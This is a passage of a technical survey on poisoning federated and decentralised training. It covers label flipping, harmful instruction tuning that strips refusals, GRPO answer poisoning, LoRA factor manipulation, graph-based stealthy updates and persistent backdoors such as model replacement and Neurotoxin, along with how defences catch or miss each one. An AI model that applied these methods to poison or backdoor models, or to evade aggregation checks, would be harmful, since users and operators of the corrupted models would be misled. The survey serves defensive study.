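Robust aggregation screens for false updates, but an attacker can corrupt a shared model without falsifying any. A malicious client can run the official training software, unmodified, on examples that train the model to behave wrongly. The server receives a correctly computed gradient but not the examples used to produce it. In decentralised reinforcement learning, an attacker can submit tampered answers and let the other participants compute the gradients. The attacks in this section don't need a trigger, so the harm shows up in ordinary use.

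### Flipped labels

The oldest version, label flipping, targets image classifiers. Malicious clients relabel all their pictures of one class as another, such as dogs as cats, and then train normally. They don't need to know anything about the model or the aggregation rule.

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, tested data poisoning on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, five of which took part in each round. Without an attack, the model recognised about 69% of dogs. This fell to 61% when 10% of the clients were malicious, to 20% when 30% were, and to zero when 40% were. Even with 40% malicious clients, overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, so anyone who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss the failure on dogs.

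The model could recover if the attackers stopped early, presumably because honest clients kept supplying correctly labelled pictures of dogs. Those clients also make the attack easier to detect, since their updates push the model's answer for dog pictures in the opposite direction from the attackers' updates. Tolpegin and colleagues found that honest and malicious updates formed clearly separate groups.

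Newer defences handle larger attacks. *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that caught every attacker on CIFAR-10 when 40% of clients flipped all their labels and clients' data differed only moderately. It excluded no honest clients in that test. When the data differed severely and nobody attacked, a version of the method with unadjusted accuracy feedback excluded an average of 18.3 of the 20 honest clients. Adjusting the feedback reduced that number to zero.

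### Teaching a language model to comply

Instruction tuning trains a language model on pairs of requests and good responses. To make the model safe, developers include harmful requests paired with refusals. A malicious client instead pairs harmful requests with detailed, helpful answers. Such pairs are easy to get, because safety researchers publish them in datasets such as BeaverTails, and an off-the-shelf model can write more.

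Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* with ten clients, three of them malicious. Each client had 500 examples, and three clients took part in each of 100 rounds. The honest clients trained on LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations. They then used a classifier called MD-Judge to count how many of the model's answers to harmful requests were safe.

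With LMSYS-Chat, 66% of answers were safe without an attack, 26% when the attackers used BeaverTails, and 11% when they used machine-written examples. The model's score for general helpfulness barely changed. In a test with WildChat and a cruder safety measure that looks for refusal phrases, one malicious client in ten was enough to cut the safety score from 79% to 55%. With Krum, the score was even lower, at 48%.

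Ye and colleagues tested six robust rules, and none came close to restoring safety. They give the largest improvement as 4 percentage points in their abstract, but their tables show improvements of up to 6 points by MD-Judge and 21 by the cruder measure.

The experiment started from Llama 2 7B before any safety training, so the attack mostly prevented the model from learning to refuse. In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) attacked four models that already refused over 96% of harmful requests, including LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Honest clients fine-tuned them on medical or maths questions. With one or five malicious clients among 15, the models gave harmful answers to more than 70% of harmful requests by round 20 in most tests with LoRA. Methods that train far fewer parameters than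 LoRA reduced this to 40–60%, but they improved medical accuracy less reliably.

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated Ye and colleagues' attack using somewhat newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both from 2024. On the Llama model, with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, safety fell from 76% to 21% when two of ten clients were malicious and to 15% when three were. Multi-Krum, the best of seven older robust rules, raised the 15% only to 21%.

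### Why harmful training looks ordinary

According to Ye and colleagues, robust rules fail because harmful and ordinary examples both teach the model to answer in detail without refusing. A client that trains on a recipe for a bomb and one that trains on a recipe for a sandwich both raise the probability that the model will start its answer with something like "Certainly! First, you need". Harmful answers contradict only the few honest examples that contain refusals, whereas a flipped label directly contradicts honest data.

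Jiang and colleagues note that honest clients with different tasks, such as translation and classification, can also pull a language model in significantly different directions. A malicious client may therefore look like an honest one with a different task. Ye and colleagues checked this with ten clients and five datasets, two of them harmful, and found that honest and malicious updates did not form visibly separate groups. Krum gave zero weight to two of the honest clients.

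Li, Ngai and colleagues varied the mix of honest data directly. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct with 12 honest and three malicious clients and measured the attack success rate on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

| Rule | All honest clients medical | All honest clients maths | Half medical, half maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.5% | 49.5% | 77.5% |
| Median | 84.5% | 40.5% | 80.0% |
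| Geometric median | 83.5% | 46.5% | 76.0% |
| DnC | 1.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0% | 3.0% | 81.0% |

ClippedClustering limits the length of each update, sorts the updates into two groups by direction and averages the larger group. That works when there are two kinds of client. With medical, maths and malicious clients, there are three kinds, and the larger group probably included the attackers. DnC failed with maths data alone, so a defence can also fail when honest clients have similar data. Checking accuracy wouldn't have revealed the poisoning, because with medical data and plain averaging, the poisoned model's score on medical questions rose from 56.9% to 64.5%.

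Tao and colleagues dispute the idea that the updates are indistinguishable. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, on labelled examples of honest and malicious LoRA updates. Its input x is the change in the B matrices of the model's first layer, scaled to length one, and it computes

$$s = \sigma(a^\top x + c)$$

where a and c are learned, and σ squashes the result into a probability that the update is malicious. The server gives suspicious clients less weight. In the test where Multi-Krum reached 21%, the best version of this defence reached 77%, slightly above the score without an attack.

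This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' result, because overall similarity between two updates depends on all their entries, while a probe can learn which few entries matter. But the probe has to be trained on examples of what it should detect. Tao and colleagues trained theirs on different examples from the same datasets that the attackers used, so the test doesn't show whether it would detect an unfamiliar kind of harmful data.

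The probe also transfers poorly to other models, needs every client to start LoRA from the same random seed, and becomes less accurate as the shared model changes. Two versions of the defence therefore fix each client's weight after round 20, which would let an attacker behave well for 20 rounds and then switch datasets. The best version avoids this by having each client train a second adapter just for inspection, but a client that breaks the protocol could presumably train that adapter on harmless data.

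### Filtering the data

Since the server can't read private data, any filter has to run on the clients' machines, and standard moderation models are too large for many of them. *FedDetox* (2026) filters on the client, but it is explicitly meant for clients who hold toxic text without knowing it, and a malicious client can turn the filter off.

Even a filter that everyone runs would miss some attacks. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on commercial fine-tuning services that uses ten innocuous question-and-answer pairs, on subjects such as building a birdhouse. Fine-tuning on them in two stages substantially weakened the safety training of small models. The survey reports no test of this attack in a federation, where averaging with honest clients might dilute the effect.

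An attacker may also want the model to refuse too much. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients train on refusals to discuss a chosen topic, and the shared model learns to refuse to discuss it too. A filter for toxic language would probably miss these examples because the refusals are polite.

### Repairing the model after training

The server can instead retrain the finished model to reduce the harm. In Ye and colleagues' version, the server fine-tunes the combined adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, some pairing harmful requests with refusals and others pairing ordinary requests with helpful answers. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, this raised the share of safe answers from 26% to 44% when the examples came from an existing dataset, 73% when the damaged model wrote them, and 84% when another language model wrote them. The last two figures exceed the 66% measured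 without an attack.

The main advantage of repair is that it doesn't require identifying the attackers, so their number matters less. When four in ten clients were malicious, repair raised the refusal-phrase score from 34% to 78%.

Li, Ngai and colleagues found a larger loss of usefulness after repair. In their test, malicious clients were active only in the first few rounds, but the attack success rate stayed high after they left because the honest clients' medical questions did not train the model to refuse harmful requests again. Correctly labelled pictures of dogs, by contrast, do correct a flipped label. A few rounds of safety training then brought the rate below 10%, but LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct lost up to 3% of its accuracy on medical questions and 20% on maths. This training used conversations about harmlessness, whereas Ye and colleagues' mixture included ordinary requests, which may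 explain why it preserved helpfulness better.

Repair seems the best of these options for a trusted server, and it takes little computation compared with training. But it only corrects behaviour that the repair examples cover. For example, training on a thousand refusals wouldn't fix a model that malicious clients had taught to recommend the wrong dose of a drug.

Other researchers aim to make the damage harder to do or easier to undo. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) strengthens a model before anyone fine-tunes it, partly by disturbing its internal numerical values during safety training so that it learns to refuse despite the disturbance. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) proposes repairing a fine-tuned model with a single example.

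### Rewarded answers with unwanted text

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a popular method of reinforcement learning for language models. The G answers to one prompt form a group, and each earns a reward r, typically 1 if the format and final result are correct and 0 otherwise. The training software then computes each answer's advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If three of 12 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The basic update is

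$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{\hat{A}_i}{|a_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|a_i|} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t})$$

Here |a_i| is the number of tokens in answer i, and π_θ(a_{i,t}) is the probability the model assigns to the answer's t-th token, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. A positive advantage makes every token in the answer more likely.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as essentially immune to attacks that corrupt human preference ratings, because GRPO doesn't use them. The paper makes an exception for decentralised training, where strangers write some of the answers. GRPO gives every part of an answer the same score, so if an attacker inserts an irrelevant phrase into a correct solution, the phrase gets the same 1.73 as the arithmetic.

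An attacker doesn't need to write most of the answers. Suppose a share q of the group is poisoned and earns a reward of 1, while all the other answers earn 0. The combined weight of the poisoned answers is then

$$q \, \hat{A} = q \, \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

This peaks at 0.5 when q = 1/2, and is still 0.4 when only a fifth of the answers are poisoned. The attack weakens as honest answers improve, because a correct answer then stands out less. If all the answers are correct, every advantage is zero.

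Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested attacks of this kind on small Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. Four nodes, one of them malicious, shared their answers, and each trained its own model on the pooled text. Within 20 iterations, the attacker could get poisoned text into more than 60% of the honest models' completions. The table shows how far each attack spread and how well two defences worked.

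| Attack | Effect on honest models | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert "All hail to the thief" | Almost 100% of answers within 40 iterations | Stopped | Stopped |
| Teach that 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90% | Not stopped | Worked until iteration 50, then faded |
| Import the attacker's code library | Over 50% | Stopped | Stopped |
| Give overlong answers | Length more than doubled | Not stopped | Not stopped |

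The false arithmetic earned a reward because the attackers changed only the equation and used the right numbers afterwards. In the honest models, the false arithmetic could carry through to the answer. One model added two rides and two rides, got five, and gave the wrong number of tickets. The code attack could be the most dangerous in practice because the library's owner can add malicious code after people start using the model.

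The arithmetic attack required the attacker to choose its own prompts, so that adding 2 and 2 came up naturally. This is possible in what Blagoev and colleagues call vertical training, where each node writes all the answers to prompts it selects. In horizontal training, all nodes answer the same prompts, and attacks fail when the malicious share is very low. Withholding the correct answers from participants didn't help, because attackers could generate several solutions and take the most common result.

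The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, though most took longer. INTELLECT-2 is about ten times as big, so its vulnerability is harder to judge.

### Checking completions

The token check in the table assumes that all nodes have the same model. Each node runs an incoming answer through its own copy and rejects it if any token is not among the 50 most likely at that point. An unexpected phrase fails this test, but "5" is apparently among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =", so the false equation passes.

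The judge is a separate model with 14 billion parameters that checks each answer and sets the reward to zero if it detects anything wrong or irrelevant. In a test of the phrase and arithmetic attacks, it accepted fewer than 4% of poisoned answers, but it also rejected a quarter of good solutions. A larger judge was worse at detecting the phrase and accepted 37% of the answers containing it. Blagoev and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt, for example by adding text that causes the judge to approve an answer.

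Overlong answers are harder to stop because they are correct and the shared model generated every token. The attacker has the model write 80 answers to a question and submits the longest of those with the highest reward. A length limit caps the damage, but it has to suit the task, since a hard problem may need a long answer.

INTELLECT-2 had some relevant protection. Prime Intellect trained the model on trusted central machines and let outsiders only write answers. A formula assigned prompts based on each worker's address and the training step, which would prevent an attacker from picking convenient sums. Workers also submitted a compact fingerprint of the model's last activations for every 32 tokens, and a validator recomputed the fingerprints to confirm that they came from the correct model.

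A worker could pass the fingerprint test by running somebody else's text through the correct model, so the validators also looked for suspiciously unlikely tokens. Another check rejected answers that stopped too early, because workers could save money that way. An attacker who wants longer answers could probably pass all of these checks by choosing the longest of 80 genuine answers.

Blagoev and colleagues suggest making the computation exactly reproducible, so that anyone who knows the random seed behind an answer can regenerate it token by token. The network would also have to assign the seed, because otherwise an attacker could try 80 seeds and submit the longest answer.

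## Poisoned LoRA updates

A malicious client can choose the numbers in its update directly instead of training on bad data, and LoRA gives it a new way to hide them. LoRA changes a weight matrix W by the product AB, but Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that most federated LoRA systems check and average the A's and the B's separately. The server multiplies only the averages, so it never examines any single client's product.

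### Normal factors, abnormal product

Suppose A and B are single numbers. Two honest clients send A = 1 and B = 1, and an attacker sends A = 1 and B = −1. Every factor has size 1, so a server that limits the size of each factor accepts them all. But the attacker's product is −1, and the combined product falls from 1 to

$$1 \times \frac{1 + 1 - 1}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A server that compared the signs of the B's would catch this, but real factors have thousands of entries, so an attacker could make many smaller shifts instead.

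With matrices, the attacker can also make the product unusually large without enlarging either factor. Suppose r = 16, and the columns of A are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, as do the rows of B. Each factor then has an overall length of 4 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and so does the product. An attacker who uses only one column of A and the matching row of B, setting the rest to zero, can keep both factors at length 4 while raising the product's length to 16.

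Separate averaging is inaccurate even without an attacker, as in the earlier example where two honest adapters cancelled out. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) breaks the combined product into two parts:

$$\bar{A}\bar{B} = \sum_i p_i^2 \, A_i B_i + \sum_{i \neq j} p_i p_j \, A_i B_j$$

Here p_i is client i's weight in the average. With ten equally weighted clients, the clients' own products get only 10% of the total weight. The other 90% goes to products of one client's A and another's B, which no client trained. *CFLoRA* (2026) adds that the resulting error compounds from round to round.

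Honest clients can also make the same correction with different factors. The pairs (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both have a product of 1, but averaging the factors separately gives 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125. *Beyond Factor Aggregation* (2026) questions whether a server should average raw factors at all, given this ambiguity. This ambiguity also makes tight limits on the factors risky, because they could exclude honest clients.

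### Gradient Assembly Poisoning

Gradient Assembly Poisoning, an attack by Dong and colleagues, assumes that the attacker controls a few clients and can submit any LoRA matrices A and B from them. The attacker knows how the server combines adapters but can't see the server's internals or other clients' data, and the controlled clients don't coordinate.

The attacker first fine-tunes a private copy of the model to give wrong answers to chosen prompts while doing well on others. This produces a target A and a target B. In each round of joint training, a malicious client then solves the following problem, where Θ stands for either A or B:

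$$\min_{\Theta_i} \; \lVert \mathbb{E}[\bar{\Theta} \mid \Theta_i] - \Theta_{\text{target}} \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \Theta_i - \Theta_i^{\text{prev}} \rVert \le \delta, \;\; \lVert \Theta_i - \mu \rVert \le \gamma$$

The malicious client brings the expected average as close to the target as it can while staying within δ of its own previous submission and within γ of the mean μ that the server broadcast. Here δ is the largest round-to-round change among the clients, and γ is the largest distance of any client from the mean. The attacker is supposed to estimate both from the server's broadcasts, although it can't tell from an average how far away the most distant client was.

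This procedure steers A and B separately and never uses their product, so it is closer to the small, repeated shifts within the honest range that Baruch and colleagues studied than to the trick with (1, −1). An attacker could presumably use much the same method against full updates.

Dong and colleagues tested it with ten clients, two of them malicious, on a public set of 15,000 instructions with answers. The table gives results without and with the attack. BLEU measures, from 0 to 1, the overlap in short word sequences between an answer and a reference answer. Perplexity is higher when the text is less predictable to a language model. The last column gives the share of answers with explicitly malicious content.

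| Model | BLEU | Perplexity | Poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 5.9 → 5.2 | 0% → 0.7% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.76 → 0.57 | 21.3 → 70.1 | 0.3% → 5.6% |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.80 → 0.71 | 14.9 → 30.4 | 1.4% → 6.6% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.77 → 0.83 | 21.6 → 33.7 | 0.4% → 3.7% |
| LLaMA-33B | 0.81 → 0.81 | 18.0 → 38.0 | 3.1% → 5.1% |

In the same paper's detailed results, LLaMA-13B's BLEU score rose to 0.83, and the attacked LLaMA-7B scored 0.71. The introduction contradicts this by reporting that LLaMA-13B's score fell from 0.83 to 0.71, and the 14.5% drop in the abstract matches those figures.

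BLEU would be weak evidence of harm even if the numbers agreed, because an answer that names the wrong capital city can share nearly all its words with the reference and a good paraphrase may share few. The share of poisoned answers is more informative. It rose for every model but stayed below 7%. Some of the paper's largest percentage increases start from small values. For example, an "833% increase in factual errors" for LLaMA-7B means that poisoned answers on geography and engineering rose from 0.8% to 7.6%. ChatGLM-6B showed the clearest general damage, with grammar errors rising from 3.9 to 13.3 per answer. The attack evidently corrupts models, but these results don't show that it can reliably produce a particular dangerous behaviour.

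The attack was faster than poisoning the training data. On ChatGLM-6B it reached its target in 33 rounds instead of 75.

Dong and colleagues also tested three defences. A limit on each factor's distance from the mean caught none of the malicious updates, as expected, because the attack is designed to stay within the honest range. FoolsGold, which flags clients with suspiciously similar updates, caught 1.2%. Spectral Signatures, which flags outliers in the main directions of variation, caught none and had a false positive rate of almost 14%. The tests didn't include Krum, the median or any check on the product of the factors.

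### Checking the product

Dong and colleagues suggest checking AB as well, but warn that this would give up some of LoRA's efficiency. The server can avoid most of that cost, because it doesn't need the full product to find its length:

$$\lVert AB \rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(B^\top A^\top A B) = \mathrm{tr}\big((A^\top A)(B B^\top)\big)$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Both matrices in the last expression are r by r. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 8, forming them takes about 520,000 multiplications, compared with 134 million for the full product. *CLASP* (2026) uses the same shortcut outside security, to compare adapters for an image generator.

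Even computing the full product takes only about as many multiplications as passing eight tokens through the same matrix, so saving compute is a poor reason to skip the check.

The length would expose the attacker whose product has length 16 instead of 4. It would miss the first attacker, because −1 and +1 are the same size. To catch that one, the server has to compare different clients' products, and a similar formula gives their inner product:

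$$\langle A_i B_i, A_j B_j \rangle = \mathrm{tr}\big((A_i^\top A_j)(B_j B_i^\top)\big)$$

In the example, this is 1 for the two honest clients and −1 for an honest client and the attacker. From these numbers, the server can calculate the distances Krum needs and the angles FoolsGold needs without forming a full product. This shortcut doesn't work for the coordinate-wise median, which needs the individual entries.

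Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, provide the closest test of these two checks, though on finished models rather than in federated training. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmful or harmless examples, then tried to tell from the weights alone which kind each resulting model had been trained on. In random pairs of one harmful and one harmless model, the harmful one had the longer update only 64–74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

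Comparing directions worked much better. They trained reference models on purely harmful answers, on refusals and on ordinary tasks, and then approximated an unknown update as a mixture of the average harmful reference μ_H and the average harmless one μ_N:

$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_H \mu_H + \gamma_N \mu_N, \qquad s = \frac{\gamma_H}{\gamma_H + \gamma_N}$$

The score s ranked the harmful model higher 91–100% of the time, and it still worked when only 5% of the training examples were harmful. But it ranked models with a backdoor higher only 23% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This rose to only 72% after Bao and colleagues added references with the same kind of backdoor. Like Tao and colleagues' probe, the method therefore needs examples of the harm it should detect. Bao and colleagues did not test it against updates designed to fool it.

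Some defences examine only one factor. Tao and colleagues' probe uses B, while *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) uses A because it found B too volatile. Each can miss an attacker who changes only the other factor. If honest clients send (A, B) = (1, 1), an attacker who sends (1, −1) has the same A as they do, and one who sends (−1, 1) has the same B.

### Averaging whole products

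Checking products is not enough if the server still averages the factors. Suppose the attacker sends (−1, −1) alongside two honest clients that send (1, 1). All three products are exactly 1, so the attacker passes any check on the products. But A and B both average 1/3, so their product is 1/9, which is worse than the 1/3 that the first attacker achieved. Averaging the products instead would give 1.

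*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* describes a defence in which the server judges each client by the product of its LoRA factors, but then takes a weighted average of the factors themselves. Limiting how far each factor can move in a round would make this weakness harder to exploit.

*FedFit* (2026) notes that the average of K clients' whole products can have rank K × r, which is too high for factors of the original size. Ten clients with r = 16 could need factors of rank 160. The paper describes compressing the average back to rank r as computationally prohibitive for large models, and compression also loses some information.

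*FraQ* (2026) suggests that the server can avoid the heavy computation. The server places the clients' weighted A's side by side and stacks their B's vertically. The product of these two larger matrices is exactly the average of the clients' products. The server then finds the most important directions from a small matrix, without forming the full-size one. It keeps enough directions to preserve a chosen share of the total, so some loss remains, but the server controls how much.

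Another option is to give every client the same fixed A and train only B. Averaging the B's then gives the exact average of the clients' products, and two clients can't send the same correction with different factors. According to *FedPA-LoRA* (2026), freezing a factor may slow training or limit what the adapter can learn.

These methods are designed to improve accuracy, and exact averaging alone doesn't stop a malicious client. The attacker who sends (1, −1) still pulls the average product down to 1/3. Exact averaging does ensure that the server applies the same products it has checked, so a robust rule can work on the right quantity.

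### Imitating the relations among honest updates

A server that compares the full products of clients' LoRA matrices can still miss a malicious update that closely imitates honest ones. Baruch and colleagues' attack shifts each parameter by an amount that honest variation could explain, but it treats parameters separately. If two parameters usually rise and fall together across honest clients, an update that raises one and lowers the other looks unusual even when both values are in the normal range.

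Several attacks try to learn such relations. *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning* (2023) uses a graph autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress a graph into short lists of numbers and rebuild it from them. The attacker eavesdrops on the honest clients' models and the global model, but needs none of the clients' training data. The attacker then uses the rebuilt relations to generate malicious models that increase the training loss. *Leverage Variational Graph Representation For Model Poisoning on Federated Learning* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses a variational version, which compresses each part of the graph into a probability distribution instead of a fixed point. Both papers report that accuracy fell gradually and that existing defences failed to detect the attack.

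Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, adapted the idea to LoRA. Their attack, AugMP, works in four steps:

- The attacker collects honest updates and selects 500 or 1,000 parameters. Each parameter becomes a point in a graph, and the link between two points measures how similarly the parameters vary across the honest clients.
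- A variational graph autoencoder learns to rebuild this graph.
- The attacker breaks the honest updates down into patterns of variation on the original graph, then puts them back together using the corresponding patterns from the rebuilt graph. This gives a first malicious update that retains much of the honest structure.
- An optimiser changes that update to increase the global model's loss, with penalties that keep its distance from the combined update and its similarity to honest updates near the permitted limits.

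The experiments had five honest clients and two malicious ones, and the task was to sort texts by topic. On Yahoo! Answers, which has ten topics, the attack lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 63.3% for DistilBERT (67 million parameters), from 64.0% to 49.1% for Pythia (160 million) and from 68.3% to 53.9% for Qwen2.5 (500 million). On AG News, which has four topics, the reductions ranged from about 6% for Qwen2.5 to 26% for Pythia. The attacked Qwen2.5 also generated fluent explanations for its wrong labels. For example, it labelled a story about MetLife selling an investment unit to BlackRock as science and technology, and its explanation incorrectly described BlackRock as a technology company.

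Limiting adapter size did not consistently protect the models. Making more parameters trainable increased the accuracy loss in DistilBERT but reduced it in Qwen2.5.

Cai and colleagues compared AugMP with random noise and with Baruch and colleagues' attack. The noise was suspiciously far from the combined update. Baruch and colleagues' updates were suspiciously close to it, closer than the honest ones, and too similar in direction. AugMP's distances and angles overlapped with those of honest clients. When Cai and colleagues replaced the graph model with a construction based on the honest mean, the malicious updates were about 60% closer than honest ones and did less damage than with the graph model.

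However, they judged stealth by these distances and angles and didn't test the attack against any robust aggregation rule. With only five honest clients, the attacker also has at most five values per parameter for learning how parameters vary together. Their formulas treat an update as one long vector made from the products of A and B, but a LoRA client sends A and B themselves, so a real attacker would have to find factors that give the desired product.

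AugMP's most questionable assumption is how much the attacker knows. In each round, the attacker needs to see some of the honest clients' updates before submitting its own. It also needs the global model, the server's detection limits and some data on which to measure the loss. Cai and colleagues assume that every participant knows the limits. In ordinary federated learning, encrypting the connections would stop a client from overhearing the others' updates. The assumption that an attacker can see them is more realistic in a network like Covenant-72B's, where peers can read one another's updates, or in a serverless network.

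### Using a graph for defence

Several of AugMP's creators also worked on the hypergraph defence, which uses a similar model on the server. Each client is a point, and the server groups it with the clients whose updates are most similar. The server then uses an autoencoder to try to rebuild these groups. It gives a client less weight if the client's place in the groups is hard to rebuild or if its position has changed a lot since the previous round.

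With five honest clients and two malicious ones, the defence gave the following accuracy, averaged over 50 rounds:

| Defence | AG News, Llama-3.2 | Yahoo! Answers, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypergraph | 91.4% | 61.1% |
| FLTrust | 90.2% | 56.5% |
| FoolsGold | 89.6% | 60.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 89.2% | 54.1% |

On AG News, the defence reduced the weight of both malicious clients to almost zero and kept all five honest ones. FoolsGold also suppressed the attackers but excluded one honest client in most rounds. The defence was only slightly more accurate than the best older rule, by 1.2 points in the first column and 0.7 in the second. The comparison includes no undefended model, so it's unclear how much damage the attack would have done without a defence. The malicious clients had to stay close to the shared model, but they didn't adapt their updates to the new defence.

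## Backdoors planted during joint training

Most of the attacks described so far do their damage in ordinary use, where a careful tester might notice it. A backdoor stays hidden until the input contains a trigger, so a tester has to know the trigger or find it by chance. Malicious clients can plant a backdoor through their updates, and honest clients can plant one unknowingly if somebody has tampered with their data.

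### What a backdoor has to do

A trigger can be a string that nobody types by chance, such as "BadMagic", which lets the attacker decide when the backdoor operates. It can also be text that ordinary users type anyway. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained a word predictor to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", which would show the attacker's advertisement to everyone who typed the phrase.

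The basic measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended output. A backdoor should also leave other behaviour unchanged. Researchers check this by measuring accuracy on clean inputs and counting how often the attacker's output appears without the trigger.

Finally, the backdoor has to survive the honest training that follows. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, define its lifespan as

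$$\ell = \max\{\,t : a(\theta_t) > \kappa\,\}$$

where t counts the rounds since the attacker last took part, a(θ_t) is the attack success rate of the model at that point, and κ is a threshold, normally 50%.

### Replacing the whole model

A client that trains on triggered examples and sends an ordinary update achieves little in a large federation, because averaging dilutes it. Model replacement, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced, gets around this by scaling the update up. Suppose the attacker is client m and has trained a backdoored model X. If p_i = n_i/n is client i's weight in FedAvg, the next shared model is

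$$w_{t+1} = w_t + p_m \Delta_m + \sum_{i \neq m} p_i \Delta_i$$

The attacker wants this to equal X. Solving for the attacker's update gives

$$\Delta_m = \frac{1}{p_m}\left(X - w_t - \sum_{i \neq m} p_i \Delta_i\right) \approx \frac{X - w_t}{p_m}$$

The exact version, which Blanchard and colleagues' proof also used, requires knowing every honest update. The approximation doesn't, because honest updates mostly cancel one another near the end of training, so the attacker can ignore their sum. With ten equally weighted clients, an attacker who wants to raise a parameter by 0.3 sends 3.0.

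Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on a 10-million-parameter word predictor trained on Reddit posts, using a scaling factor of 100 for both. One malicious client in a single round raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on clean inputs, whereas poisoned data without scaling failed. An attacker who took part repeatedly needed to control only 8 of about 80,000 Reddit users to reach an average success rate of 50%.

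Backdoors planted in early rounds faded quickly because honest updates were still large and overwrote them. Backdoors triggered by common phrases also faded faster than those triggered by rare ones, probably because honest users' posts contained the common phrases.

Krum made the attack easier because it adopts a single update in full. The attacker doesn't need to scale the update and only has to submit a backdoored model close to the current one.

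### Clipping and noise

A server can easily shorten an update that is 100 times the normal length. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested this defense, called norm clipping, in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), using handwritten digits from 3,383 people and 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. If the clients have equal weights and the server clips updates to length 3, one attacker can move the model by at most 3/30 = 0.1 in a round.

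That limit stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, since most updates from honest clients had a length below 2. A looser limit of 5 did not stop the attack, but adding a little random noise to the model as well helped. The attack also worked much less well when under 1% of clients were malicious.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found clipping and noise less effective. With 1,000 clients per round, 5% of them malicious, the backdoor still worked for some trigger sentences, and settings strict enough to stop it greatly reduced the model's accuracy. The two results are compatible because clipping limits each attacker's contribution separately, and 50 attackers in a round can together move the model up to 50 times as far as one.

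Clipping has at least made it harder for an attacker to take over the model in one round. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes this attack, known as model replacement, as highly effective but less realistic than slowly embedding a backdoor over several rounds.

### Making a backdoor last

The next attacks were designed to make changes that need only small updates or that honest training won't undo. One approach uses rare inputs, such as pictures of Southwest Airlines planes, which the attacker labels as trucks. Few honest clients have such pictures, so few honest updates correct the label.

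Another approach splits the trigger among malicious clients. Each client trains on one piece, such as one corner of a pattern of pixels, and the attacker later presents all the pieces together. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) includes these distributed backdoors in its history of attacks on federated learning.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues' Neurotoxin attack instead chooses parameters that other clients seldom change. A small number of entries account for most of an honest update's norm, so the attacker finds the largest 1% or so of entries in the previous round's combined update and sets the same entries to zero in the malicious update. The backdoor is then stored in the remaining parameters, where honest training is less likely to overwrite it.

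Zhang, Panda and colleagues had the server clip updates in all their experiments. On a Reddit word predictor with a common phrase as the trigger, Neurotoxin increased the backdoor's lifespan from 17 rounds to 70. With a single common word as the trigger, the lifespan rose from 32 rounds to 122. Adding noise in the common-phrase test reduced Neurotoxin's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41, and the ordinary backdoor's from 17 to 13. They suggest that noise affects Neurotoxin more because it also reaches the parameters that honest updates barely change, whereas an ordinary backdoor already has to withstand honest updates.

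A server can resist Neurotoxin by applying only the largest entries of the combined update, although this did not stop the attack entirely. The compression in Covenant-72B looks similar but offers less protection because each peer selects its own largest entries. An attacker could therefore send exactly the entries that the others leave at zero.

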